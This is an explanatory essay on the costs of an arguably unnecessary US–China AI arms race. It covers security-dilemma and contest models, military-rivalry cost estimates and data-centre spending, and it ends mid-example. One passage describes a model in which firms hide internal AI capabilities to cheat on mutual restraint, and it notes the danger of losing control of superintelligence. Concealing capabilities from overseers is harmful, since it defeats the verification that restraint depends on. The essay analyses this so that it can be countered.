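# The economic and opportunity costs of an unnecessary US–China AI arms race

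## What makes a race unnecessary and how its cost is counted

An arms race is a competition in which two states build up their capabilities because each fears falling behind. Officials in the United States and China, the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), increasingly describe their rivalry in AI this way. The race is unnecessary if each state would have accepted limits had it known the other would too. Its economic cost is what the two countries spend on racing beyond what they would have spent under those limits. Its opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use of the same money, people, electricity and materials. No one has published an accepted total for either cost. Some of the available figures come from budgets and company accounts, others come from economic models, and a few are only illustrative.

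### The technology, the rivalry and the possible limits

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train these models with software that processes enormous amounts of text and other data, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model to improve its predictions. Training requires AI chips, which are processors that perform huge numbers of calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known ones. Data centres house thousands of these chips and supply them with power and cooling. After training, the same kinds of chips and data centres run the model for its users, so an outsider can rarely tell whether a data centre is being used for a race or for ordinary business.

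Policymakers in both countries tie AI to national power, military superiority and the security of the regime, according to *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its adversaries. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the American case in November 2026, saying that US companies must keep their lead (the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of the other's) because it is the best defence against Chinese models that attackers use in cyberspace (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Washington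 protects that lead with export controls, which are legal limits on selling goods or technology abroad.

Security explains only part of the spending, though. Much of the investment on both sides has a commercial motive and would probably happen without any rivalry. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes American investors betting on frontier models because they expect large productivity gains soon, while China spreads narrower investments across manufacturing and consumer products. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) likewise disputes that there is a single finish line, arguing that the two countries are not converging on the same path.

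The alternative to racing is mutual restraint, a formal or tacit arrangement in which both states limit how fast or how far they push the most capable AI while ordinary AI business continues. Dario Amodei, who heads the American company Anthropic, has proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their own successors. Gao Wen, a Chinese government adviser who rejects a general slowdown, would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Neither rule would restrict translation services or factory robots. *Arms Races and Cooperation* examines how states can arrive at limits through unilateral action, tacit bargaining and negotiation.

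Neither government has accepted restraint of this kind. According to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), their September 2026 summit produced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but no agreement to slow down. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding does not slow AI development, and Bessent said that it had nothing to do with the competition.

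NIPP (2026), an American defence-policy institute, objects to the idea of limits on AI. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability that negotiators cannot count and cap as they would missiles, and that the real contest is over inputs such as computing power, chip factories and talent. It also says that China is behind in several critical areas and would gain from slowing everyone else. The first point is a serious one for anyone who has to verify an agreement, but it is more of a help than a problem when counting costs, because inputs have prices, and one can track spending on chips, power and salaries without settling how a treaty would work.

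### Rational and suboptimal arming

Whether limits would have served the two countries better than a race depends on the circumstances each faced. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether a buildup is the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If the state's circumstances require a buildup, arming is rational and remains the best policy even after accounting for the risk that it provokes war. If the buildup is poorly suited to those circumstances, it is suboptimal because the state spends money on arms and ends up less secure than it would have been with restraint.

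Whether American spending to stay ahead of China in AI is wasteful depends on whether China would keep to limits, which can't be determined from the spending itself. If China would use the strongest models to break into American power grids and no agreement would stop it, the spending buys protection and isn't wasted, even if the amount is enormous. If China would have kept to limits, the same chips and data centres buy safety that the limits would have provided for far less money, and they may well make both countries less safe.

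History gives some reason to suspect that an arms race is unnecessary. According to Pankratz's review, Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* examines the German naval and army buildups before the First World War, the Japanese and American navies between the wars, and the American nuclear arsenal in the Cold War, and finds that nearly all the states made themselves less secure by arming. Pankratz doubts how far such cases can guide policy, since they assume great powers of roughly equal rank, which he thought no longer existed. That objection is weaker for AI, where two large powers do face each other. But a handful of famous races is a selected sample, so the high share of mistakes among them is weak evidence of how likely any particular race is to be a mistake.

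An unnecessary race also does not require hostile aims on either side, because the steps one state takes to protect itself can look like a threat to the other. In GW Research (2011), a George Washington University magazine, Glaser considered a China and a United States that each want only enough security to defend themselves, and concluded that they could still end up in armed conflict.

People often confuse whether a state was right to arm with whether the race was unnecessary. Glaser's test is whether arming was the state's best option. A race is unnecessary if each state would have kept to limits had it known that the other would. Suppose that both would have done so, but each government had evidence for only a one-in-three chance of the other's good faith and thought that falling behind would be a catastrophe, so both raced. A historian with access to both archives would call the race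 unnecessary, even though neither government acted unreasonably given what it knew. Conversely, a government that races out of panic, or because domestic interests push it, acts unreasonably even if the race is not unnecessary because its rival is in fact about to cheat.

Measuring the waste requires knowing whether the other side would have kept to limits, which no one knows while the race is on. Every figure for the cost of an unnecessary race therefore holds only if the other side would have done so.

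During the Cold War, the United States both overestimated and underestimated Soviet forces. People who think governments always exaggerate the enemy usually cite the "missile gap", the false American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. But the strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1974), drawing on two Defense Secretaries' annual presentations to Congress, found that American officials later underestimated the future size of Soviet offensive forces, just as the idea that they regularly overestimated it was taking hold. Fear of a rival is therefore weak evidence in either direction, and a claim that the AI race is unnecessary needs evidence about AI and about China.

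### From a gross total to a cost

Gross spending is everything a country spends on an activity, whatever the motive. Calculating the cost of an unnecessary race from that figure takes several corrections. To see how much they matter, suppose a country spends $100 billion in a year on data centres for AI.

Spending in a race has to be compared with spending under mutual restraint, not with zero. Under limits on frontier development, companies would still build data centres for search, office software and other services that customers pay for. If companies spend $100 billion in a race and would have spent $60 billion on that ordinary business anyway, the excess is $40 billion.

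That $40 billion is avoidable spending, the part of gross spending that an agreement would remove. The rivalry between the two states causes only part of it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. If the superpowers were friends but the companies still competed for customers, spending might fall only from $100 billion to $85 billion. The $15 billion difference is race-driven spending, which would not have happened without the rivalry between the two states. The other $25 billion comes from competition between firms, which an agreement on frontier models would also restrain.

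The race-driven cost can also be larger than the avoidable cost. An agreement to limit frontier models might leave export controls in force and both governments still subsidising their own chip factories. The rivalry caused that spending, but the agreement would not remove it. The race-driven figure therefore measures what the rivalry has done to the economy, while the avoidable figure measures what a treaty would save and should specify which treaty it assumes.

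Some assets built for a race remain useful after it ends. A power line or a building put up for frontier training can serve ordinary customers for decades, and a chip can do so for a few years before better ones displace it. The race's cost should be reduced by what these assets are worth to their later users, which may be much less than the assets cost. If the $40 billion left behind assets worth $12 billion to ordinary businesses, the remaining cost is $28 billion.

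The count should also exclude transfers, which are payments that move money from one group to another without using up resources. When a government gives a chipmaker $5 billion, taxpayers are poorer and shareholders richer by the same amount, and the country as a whole has so far lost almost nothing. The resource cost arises when the company hires engineers and pours concrete that could have been used elsewhere. Scarcity profits are also transfers. If $8 billion of the remaining $28 billion is extra profit that chip sellers earn because buyers are desperate, the race used up $20 billion of resources, a fifth of the headline figure. When a Chinese buyer pays that extra profit to an American seller, it is a real loss to China and a gain to the United States, and it cancels out only in a total for both countries.

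Finally, the same dollar can be counted more than once. A chip's price appears in its maker's revenue and again in the buyer's capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. If the state paid for part of the factory, some of the money appears a third time in the subsidy budget. A total should therefore assign each dollar to only one channel. Double counting is a bookkeeping error, unlike duplication, which is a real loss because the two countries each pay for something that one effort, shared or traded, could have supplied to both.

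### A worked case: the $3.4 trillion military rivalry

The closest published estimate of the cost of rivalry with China concerns conventional military power. *The Costs of Militarized Rivalry with China* (Kavanagh, 2026) estimates that the US government spent about $3.4 trillion, in 2024 dollars, on military competition with China from 2012 to 2024. That is roughly $260 billion a year, or 5 percent of all federal spending and about 30 percent of defence spending in the period. The Costs of War project at Brown University published the paper in March 2026. Kavanagh directs military analysis at Defense Priorities, a think tank that argues for fewer US military commitments abroad.

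The period starts with President Obama's "pivot to Asia", which he announced in November 2011. For each part of the government, Kavanagh multiplied the published budget by the share she judged to be aimed at China.

| Part of the budget | Share assigned to the rivalry | Billions of 2024 dollars, 2012–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Navy and Marine Corps | 50% (Marines 100% from 2021) | 1,127 |
| Defence agencies | 30% | 850 |
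| Air Force and Space Force | 30% | 509 |
| Army | 30% | 490 |
| Intelligence programmes | 15% | 200 |
| Nuclear stockpile (Department of Energy) | 50% | 120 |
| Military construction | 100% in Asia, 50% for defence production at home | 52 |
| Supplementary defence bills | 50% of one, about a third of the other | 24 |
| Coast Guard | 10% at most | 1.5 to 16 |
| State Department | Military aid to Asian partners only | 1.85 |

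The 30 percent is based on the argument that US forces divided their effort among the Middle East, Europe and Asia, with a little left for everywhere else, so about a third went to Asia, where China is the main concern. For intelligence, Kavanagh assumed that about 30 percent of the work concerns China and that half of that is military. The total is a modelled figure because it combines measured budgets with shares based on judgement. It is sensitive to those shares, and cutting the 30 percent to 20 percent for the Army, the Air and Space Forces and the defence agencies would lower it by some $616 billion.

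Kavanagh considers her estimate conservative. She left out military pay, which could have added about $700 billion, as well as the separate war accounts for Iraq and Afghanistan and the interest on government debt. She excluded pay because the armed forces would probably be about the same size without the rivalry. This is the comparison with restraint, but she did not apply it to the largest lines of the budget. Her total counts half of the Navy's procurement, research and operating budget, including the upkeep of ships that the country would want anyway to protect trade routes.

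Kavanagh writes that the best measure of the race's cost would be the spending beyond what an alternative strategy, a "cold peace", would require. Under that strategy, the United States would accept China as a military peer in the region, give up any commitment to defend Taiwan, leave its allies to lead their own defence, and keep only the forces needed to protect its economic interests and treaty ties. China would accept that the United States was not going to withdraw fully. Kavanagh does not calculate what a cold peace would cost. She outlines two ways to estimate the excess spending but tries neither. The first would project spending from the Pentagon's pre-2012 plans and look for increases above that trend. The second would estimate the cost of the forces needed for a cold peace and subtract it from actual spending. She thinks the second makes the most sense in theory, but it would be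 harder to carry out, and the answer would depend on a subjective choice of the "right" strategy.

The excess depends on what a cold peace would have cost. If it had cost half of the $3.4 trillion that the United States spent, the excess would be $1.7 trillion, and if it had cost four-fifths, about $680 billion. Both fractions are invented, and the spending total doesn't help to choose between them. An analyst who thinks the threat calls for more spending would find no excess. Brookings' *Achieving peace through strength in the 2020s*, for example, argues for a somewhat larger defence budget. Even a well-founded excess would count as the cost of an *unnecessary* race only if China would have kept its side of the cold peace. Anyone calculating that cost would also have to subtract the value of ships and runways that stay useful.

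Kavanagh's $3.4 trillion figure also covers only American spending, and it excludes private investment in AI and the cost of AI export controls, which are two of the main expenses of an AI race. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the AI race costs.

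## How a mistaken belief about a rival turns into spending

Suppose that the United States and China would each accept limits on frontier AI if the other did, but neither knows this about the other. As a precaution, American officials fund extra computing power and block sales of the best chips to China. Officials in Beijing read this as an attempt to keep their country weak, so they subsidise a chip industry that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers and push Chinese companies to build stronger models. Washington sees the new factories and models and concludes that China was racing all along. That conclusion supports a larger budget the next year, and the cycle repeats. Both governments have acted defensively, yet each now has more apparent evidence of the other's hostility than it had at the start.

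### The security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis helped make this argument famous in the 1970s as the security dilemma. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly describes competition over AI as growing out of states' need to protect themselves rather than a wish to dominate.

The cycle depends on the rival misreading a precaution, which is easy to do. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models a state that wants only security facing a "greedy" state that values conquest for its own sake. On average, the security-seeking state arms more, because it has to deter an attack, while the greedy state gains nothing from a large army it never gets to use. An observer who took the larger arsenal as a sign of greed would therefore mistake the security-seeking state for the greedy one.

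Governments can also copy each other's mistakes. A blog post from SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, describes leaders who cannot judge a danger for themselves and so watch what other states do. Once enough states have armed, the next one gives their visible build-ups more weight than its own private information, and all of them may arm even though each has evidence that it need not. The argument requires a series of decision-makers who each watch the earlier ones, so it probably fits allied governments and investors better than Washington and Beijing.

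For AI, the evidence of a spiral is suggestive but thin. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan was published. A Chinese participant there said that it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. If that reaction was typical, the American declaration weakened the people in China who might have favoured restraint. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) likewise warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. But it also points out that neither country has imposed the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls,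 for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips. A government convinced that it was in an all-out race would be very unlikely to loosen such controls.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

Better information would stop a spiral only if each side would hold back once it trusted the other. In a prisoner's dilemma neither would, because racing is the better choice for each side whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives a nuclear example in which building weapons costs 1 and lets a state take 2 from an unarmed rival. If both states arm, each loses 1. If only one arms, it gains 1 and the other loses 2, so a government that knew its rival would stay unarmed would still arm. A race with these payoffs is wasteful, but it is not unnecessary in the sense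 used here, because neither state would have kept to limits.

In an assurance game (also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma), each of two states does best to hold back if the other holds back and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint and a race can both last, but both states prefer mutual restraint. They may end up racing only because each expects the other to, and that race is unnecessary.

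The same essay shows how AI could fit either description. Two countries have equal chances of being first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The winner gains what the loser loses, but there is some chance that the winner loses control of its system, which is a disaster for both. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the essay's formulas give these payoffs:

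| | 5% chance of disaster | 20% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Race while the rival holds back | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Hold back while the rival races | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |

A government does better by racing against a restrained rival than by joining it in restraint when the risk of disaster is 5 percent, but worse when the risk is 20 percent. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game at 10 percent, and in general at W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from disaster. The formula does not include the harm from losing the race, so fear of losing cannot turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. That fear does raise how confident a government must be in its rival's restraint before it will hold back.

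Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence would be an assurance game for another reason. States would race only if they thought superintelligence could overwhelm any military. But a system that powerful would give the losing state a reason to attack before it was finished, and it would be especially dangerous if its builders lost control of it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as skilled people.) It defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always becomes less secure. The formula leaves out disaster because the paper treats domination by a rival as an immediate danger and loss of control over AI as a future one. The disagreement is therefore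 mostly about which dangers governments take into account, and there is some support for the paper's pessimistic view. Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

Real rivals are also unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race in which one state leads and racing carries an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Racing is the only stable outcome when the lead is small and each state fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. As the perceived cost of catastrophe rises, the outcome begins to depend on trust, and when the cost is high enough, both states pause whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses and the state behind races to overtake it. American restraint would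 then be a mistake, even if both governments spoke sincerely of cooperation.

Fearon notes that political scientists have long used a repeated prisoner's dilemma to represent arms control, since states that deal with each other year after year can punish cheating by racing later. If that threat is strong enough, each state does best by holding back when its rival does, which in effect makes the game an assurance game.

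### How much of the prize a contest uses up

Economists estimate the waste in such rivalries with contest models, in which rivals spend to win a prize and the losers do not get their spending back. In the simplest version, two sides compete for a prize worth V, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first side can expect to gain

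xV/(x + y) − x.

Each side keeps spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar. This happens when yV/(x + y)² = 1, where x is its own spending, y is its rival's, and V is the value of the prize. Identical sides spend the same amount, so x = y and the condition becomes V/(4x) = 1. Each side therefore spends V/4, and together they spend half the value of the prize.

If the prize is worth 400, each side spends 100. Each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 200, so its expected gain is 100. Neither side can do better by changing only its own spending. If its rival still spends 100, cutting back to 50 would reduce its expected gain to about 83, and going up to 150 would reduce it to 90. If both spent almost nothing, each would still have an even chance of winning and would keep almost all of the 200.

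Data centres, unlike missiles, also serve customers. If each dollar of spending returns b dollars in civilian value, a dollar spent on racing has a net cost of 1 − b, and the same calculation now gives spending of V/(4(1 − b)) per side. At b = 0.5, each side spends 200 instead of 100 and gets half of it back, so its net loss is still 100. Civilian uses lower the net cost of each dollar spent, but both sides respond by spending more, until they lose as much as before. Neither total spending nor the usefulness of the data centres is therefore a reliable measure of how much the race wastes.

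That result assumes that b stays constant, which is unrealistic. At b = 0.9 the formula gives spending of 1,000 per side, and at b = 1 it is undefined. In practice, the first data centres have plenty of paying customers and later ones have fewer. Suppose that the first 80 each side spends earns back every dollar and anything beyond that earns back nothing. Each side still spends 100, because its last dollar earns nothing from civilian use, but its net loss is only 20. When civilian returns fall in this way, the loss is at most V/4 and can be far lower.

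The two countries may also value the prize differently. If the United States values it at 400 and China at 100, the United States spends 64 and China 16, for a total of 80 instead of the 200 they would spend if both valued it at 400. If the United States wrongly believes that China also values the prize at 400, it spends 100. A China that still valued the prize at 100 would then drop out, because any spending would cost more than its expected gain. But if American spending convinces China that the prize is worth 400, China spends 100 as well. Total spending rises from 80 to 200, and the American belief becomes correct. Because extra spending by one side of a contest can discourage the other, a spiral requires a change in what the rival believes about the prize.

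That prize may not exist. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* observes that none of the governments and companies competing for supremacy in AI has a clear vision of what winning looks like. If the prize of 400 is worth nothing, each side ends up 100 poorer instead of 100 richer. If the prize is only power over the other side, one country's gain is the other's loss, and together they have wasted everything they spent beyond the civilian value. These numbers are illustrative, unlike those from the Bank for International Settlements' calibrated contest model of AI investment.

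A contest model can estimate the waste once both sides have entered, but it does not explain an unnecessary race. If the prize is worth 400 and a rival spends only 1, the best response is to spend 19 for a 95 percent chance of winning. In a single contest of this kind, neither side would keep to limits even if it trusted the other completely. A shared danger could make both rivals hold back.

### Why racing and restraint can both last

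Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model such a danger with two competing firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutional readiness, advances at a fixed speed g below 1, whereas in other models firms choose how much safety to give up for speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face a disaster hazard, a chance of disaster in each period that rises or stays the same as that firm moves further past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because existing capabilities remain past the threshold until safety catches up.

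Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing, in which both firms always develop at full speed, and pacing. Under pacing, firms that are level with each other race up to the safety threshold and then advance no faster than it rises. If they are somewhat past it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are far past it, they keep racing because waiting would cost too much. When one firm is behind, it races to catch up while the leader decides when to wait.

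A pattern is an equilibrium if neither firm would gain by departing from it. Which pattern is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. The middle column of the table uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the values in one of the paper's examples.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Pattern that can last |
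|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Only pacing |

A firm that races instead of pacing gains 1 − g in speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and racing is worth the danger to both when the hazard is lower than that. If a firm speeds up while its rival's speed stays the same, its profits grow faster by a larger amount, (1 − g)α. When the hazard exceeds this larger amount, a firm does better to slow down even if its rival keeps racing. When the hazard is between the two amounts, a firm does better to slow down only if its rival will too.

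Unnecessary races can arise between the cutoffs, where expectations alone can lead firms to the worse outcome. In the example, the effective hazard is 0.9. If the firms start level on the threshold, the formulas give each firm a value of 0.40 per unit of its current profit from pacing forever and about 0.345 from racing forever. Racing therefore lowers each firm's value by about 14 percent, but neither firm can recover the loss by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a leader that paces until its rival catches up and then resumes racing, while the rival races throughout. The leader ends up with 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced immediately. That small difference is enough to make a well-informed leader race.

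Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain for a similar reason. Firms can keep pacing between the cutoffs because each knows that if it cheats, the other will start racing. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm develop models internally and reveal them only after a delay. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, a cheating firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead afterward. As long as the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive a delay up to some maximum length. Independent evaluators who report on internal models would shorten the delay and so make pacing possible in more cases.

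In Fearon's arms model, two equal states stop arming once neither could win by secretly building one more unit. One unit each is enough if an attacker needs three times the defender's force to win, but each state builds eleven if an attacker needs only a 10 percent advantage. States also build more when they are worse at noticing a rival's sudden build-up. This arming involves no mistake about the rival's aims, so some spending would remain even if the two governments understood each other perfectly.

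Fudenberg and Koh model firms, and they suggest only in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Development also has no direct cost in the model, so the model can help to explain why two rivals race but cannot be used to estimate how much money they waste. Some differences between firms and states favour restraint. A disaster costs these firms only their profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to society, as governments presumably would. But a government may mind a rival's progress more than a firm does, which would bring β closer to α. With a constant hazard, this lowers the bottom cutoff and leaves the top one unchanged. Hostility would then widen the range of risks over which the players' expectations determine whether they race or show restraint.

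Governments can try to change those expectations. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) analyses a state that expects to gain a decisive lead and wants to convince a frightened rival that it will not use that lead against the rival's sovereignty. The state's gain from exploiting its lead depends partly on the signal it sent beforehand, so a promise can be credible if the state would lose a lot by breaking it.

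### Who benefits from the story of a race

Companies can influence what governments believe about a rival. In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim describe how American technology companies have used the story of a race with China to ask for contracts, lighter regulation and other policies. Lu set out much of the evidence in an article for Transformer, an online publication that Hashim edits.

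The New Yorker reported that in 2017 Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and the software company Palantir, which gave similar warnings, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Defence officials used the same argument, and the Pentagon's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

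Companies and investors have also used the story of a race with China to argue for looser regulation. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In its submission for the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), an analysis of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, finds that industry witnesses first linked unrestricted AI development to American values and that several senators then did the same. At a hearing in May 2025, senators from both parties talked about beating China while Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025).

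The story of a race with China can support opposite policies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has cited the danger of a Chinese lead to argue for tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. This kind of promotion has a precedent in research from the 1990s, described by SIPRI, showing that arms makers spread false rumours about foreign military programmes and played countries off against one another.

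The evidence shows clearly who told the story and what they wanted, but it is much weaker on how much effect they had. The Pentagon might have bought the same software without any warnings about China, and nobody has estimated what share of AI spending the lobbying caused. Transformer also discloses an interest of its own, since its main funder supported research groups that appear to have influenced the Biden administration's chip controls.

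A profit motive does not make the story false either. Lu argues that it is exaggerated, mostly on the basis of Chinese policy. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy does not mention AGI, and Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole focus on several other races, such as the one to make models more efficient. But Roussel and colleagues mention that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Even if China is not aiming for AGI, that does not mean it has agreed to limits on its most capable models. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. If so, much of the avoidable spending is not driven by rivalry with China.

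The main reply to the lobbying account is that many people who tell the story believe it, some with good reason. Transformer accepts that some are "true believers with legitimate concerns". Axios reporters found that senior Biden officials were even blunter about beating China in private than in public, which is hard to explain if the fear was only for show. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) finds that cold war talk comes largely from officials and commentators who see AI as vital to national security because it has both civilian and military uses. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* doubts key parts of the story but calls the competition real and the risks genuine.

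Sincere fear of China and successful lobbying can produce the same budget, but evidence affects them differently. Proof that China would keep to limits might persuade a fearful official to spend less, but a contractor whose sales depend on that fear would have a strong incentive to dispute the proof.

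## Data-centre investment and the part caused by rivalry

Data centres are the largest expense in AI, and companies pay for most of them out of profits and borrowed money. In late summer 2026, the credit rating agency Moody's expected six American hyperscalers, companies that run data centres on an enormous scale, to spend more than $785 billion on capital expenditure that year and close to $1 trillion in 2027 (Caixin Global). Insurance Journal (2026) lists the six as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave. Moody's expected the leading Chinese technology companies to spend about $140 billion in 2026 and $165 billion in 2027, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*.

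Forecasts of American spending rose quickly during the year. In January, Moody's expected the same six companies to invest only about $500 billion in data centres in 2026. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks what the four biggest spenders tell their investors:

| Company | Capex planned for 2026, as of January | As of late October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
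| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so most of the year's total is now recorded spending. Microsoft's plan is $5 billion lower than in July, but only because other companies delivered capacity late.

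Chinese spending has also accelerated. Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025, according to City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars*. Alibaba spent 50.5 billion yuan, 60 percent more than a year earlier.

Moody's forecasts for the two countries add up to $925 billion for 2026. The American forecast is a minimum and Tencent has since sped up its investment, so the calculations below use $940 billion, which is less than 2 percent higher.

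This total is a rough measure of spending on AI. It includes some investment that has little to do with AI, since Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power, accounted for only $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter. It also leaves out some large investors, such as SpaceX, which plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Hyperscalers also rent many data centres from other owners. In February, Moody's (2026) counted $969 billion of lease commitments at five hyperscalers, mostly for leases that had yet to start. Adding those leases to the total could count the same building twice.

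### What the money buys and how long it lasts

According to its accounts, Alphabet put about 65 percent of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent went into data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

Six years may be too long an estimate of an AI chip's useful life. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts it at one to three years, because heat and electrical stress wear chips out and better chips make them obsolete. Nvidia's GB200, for example, runs models four to five times as fast as its older H100. The estimate of physical wear relies partly on one unnamed Google engineer. An outdated chip can also still earn money while customers are short of computing power, so useful life probably varies a good deal with demand.

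*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives a simplified condition for the investment to pay off:

annual AI revenue ≥ capex/L + running costs + rK,

where L is the useful life of the equipment, K is the capital invested and r is the annual cost of that capital. Suppose that a company spends $100 billion and, like Alphabet, puts $65 billion of it into servers. If the servers last six years, they must bring in about $11 billion a year just to cover their purchase price. If they last three years, they must bring in about $22 billion.

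About two-thirds of the money spent on a race would go into equipment that might be worth little after three years. If an agreement ended the race, any estimate of the race's cost should therefore subtract only a modest amount for what remains useful, unless ordinary customers could use the chips straight away.

Some of the extra spending pays for higher prices, not more computing power. Alibaba listed more expensive chip components among the reasons for its rising capital spending (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute at Finland's central bank, reports that the value of China's chip imports rose by 58 percent in the first seven months of 2026, while the volume rose by only about 8 percent. These figures imply that the average price rose by about 46 percent, although part of that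 could reflect a shift to better chips. To the extent that higher prices only raise sellers' profits, they transfer money from buyers to sellers without using more resources, so resource use has grown more slowly than capital spending.

### A contest between firms

Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *The AI investment race*, asks whether companies are investing too much. He is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves the world's central banks. In his model, firms compete for a few dominant market positions. Investment by the whole industry improves the technology, but a handful of winners receive most of the revenue. Each firm therefore has a reason to invest to take business from its rivals, and it ignores their losses.

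A simplified example shows how this leads to overinvestment. Suppose four firms each have 25 units of computing capacity and together earn 100 in revenue. One of them adds 5 units, which raises its share of capacity from 25 percent to 28.6 percent. If customers buy much more because prices fall, total revenue might rise to 104. The firm's revenue would then grow by 4.7, most of it from new business. If total revenue stays at 100, the firm still gains 3.6, all of it taken from the other three. It would therefore profit from expanding at any cost below 3.6, even though the industry earns nothing extra.

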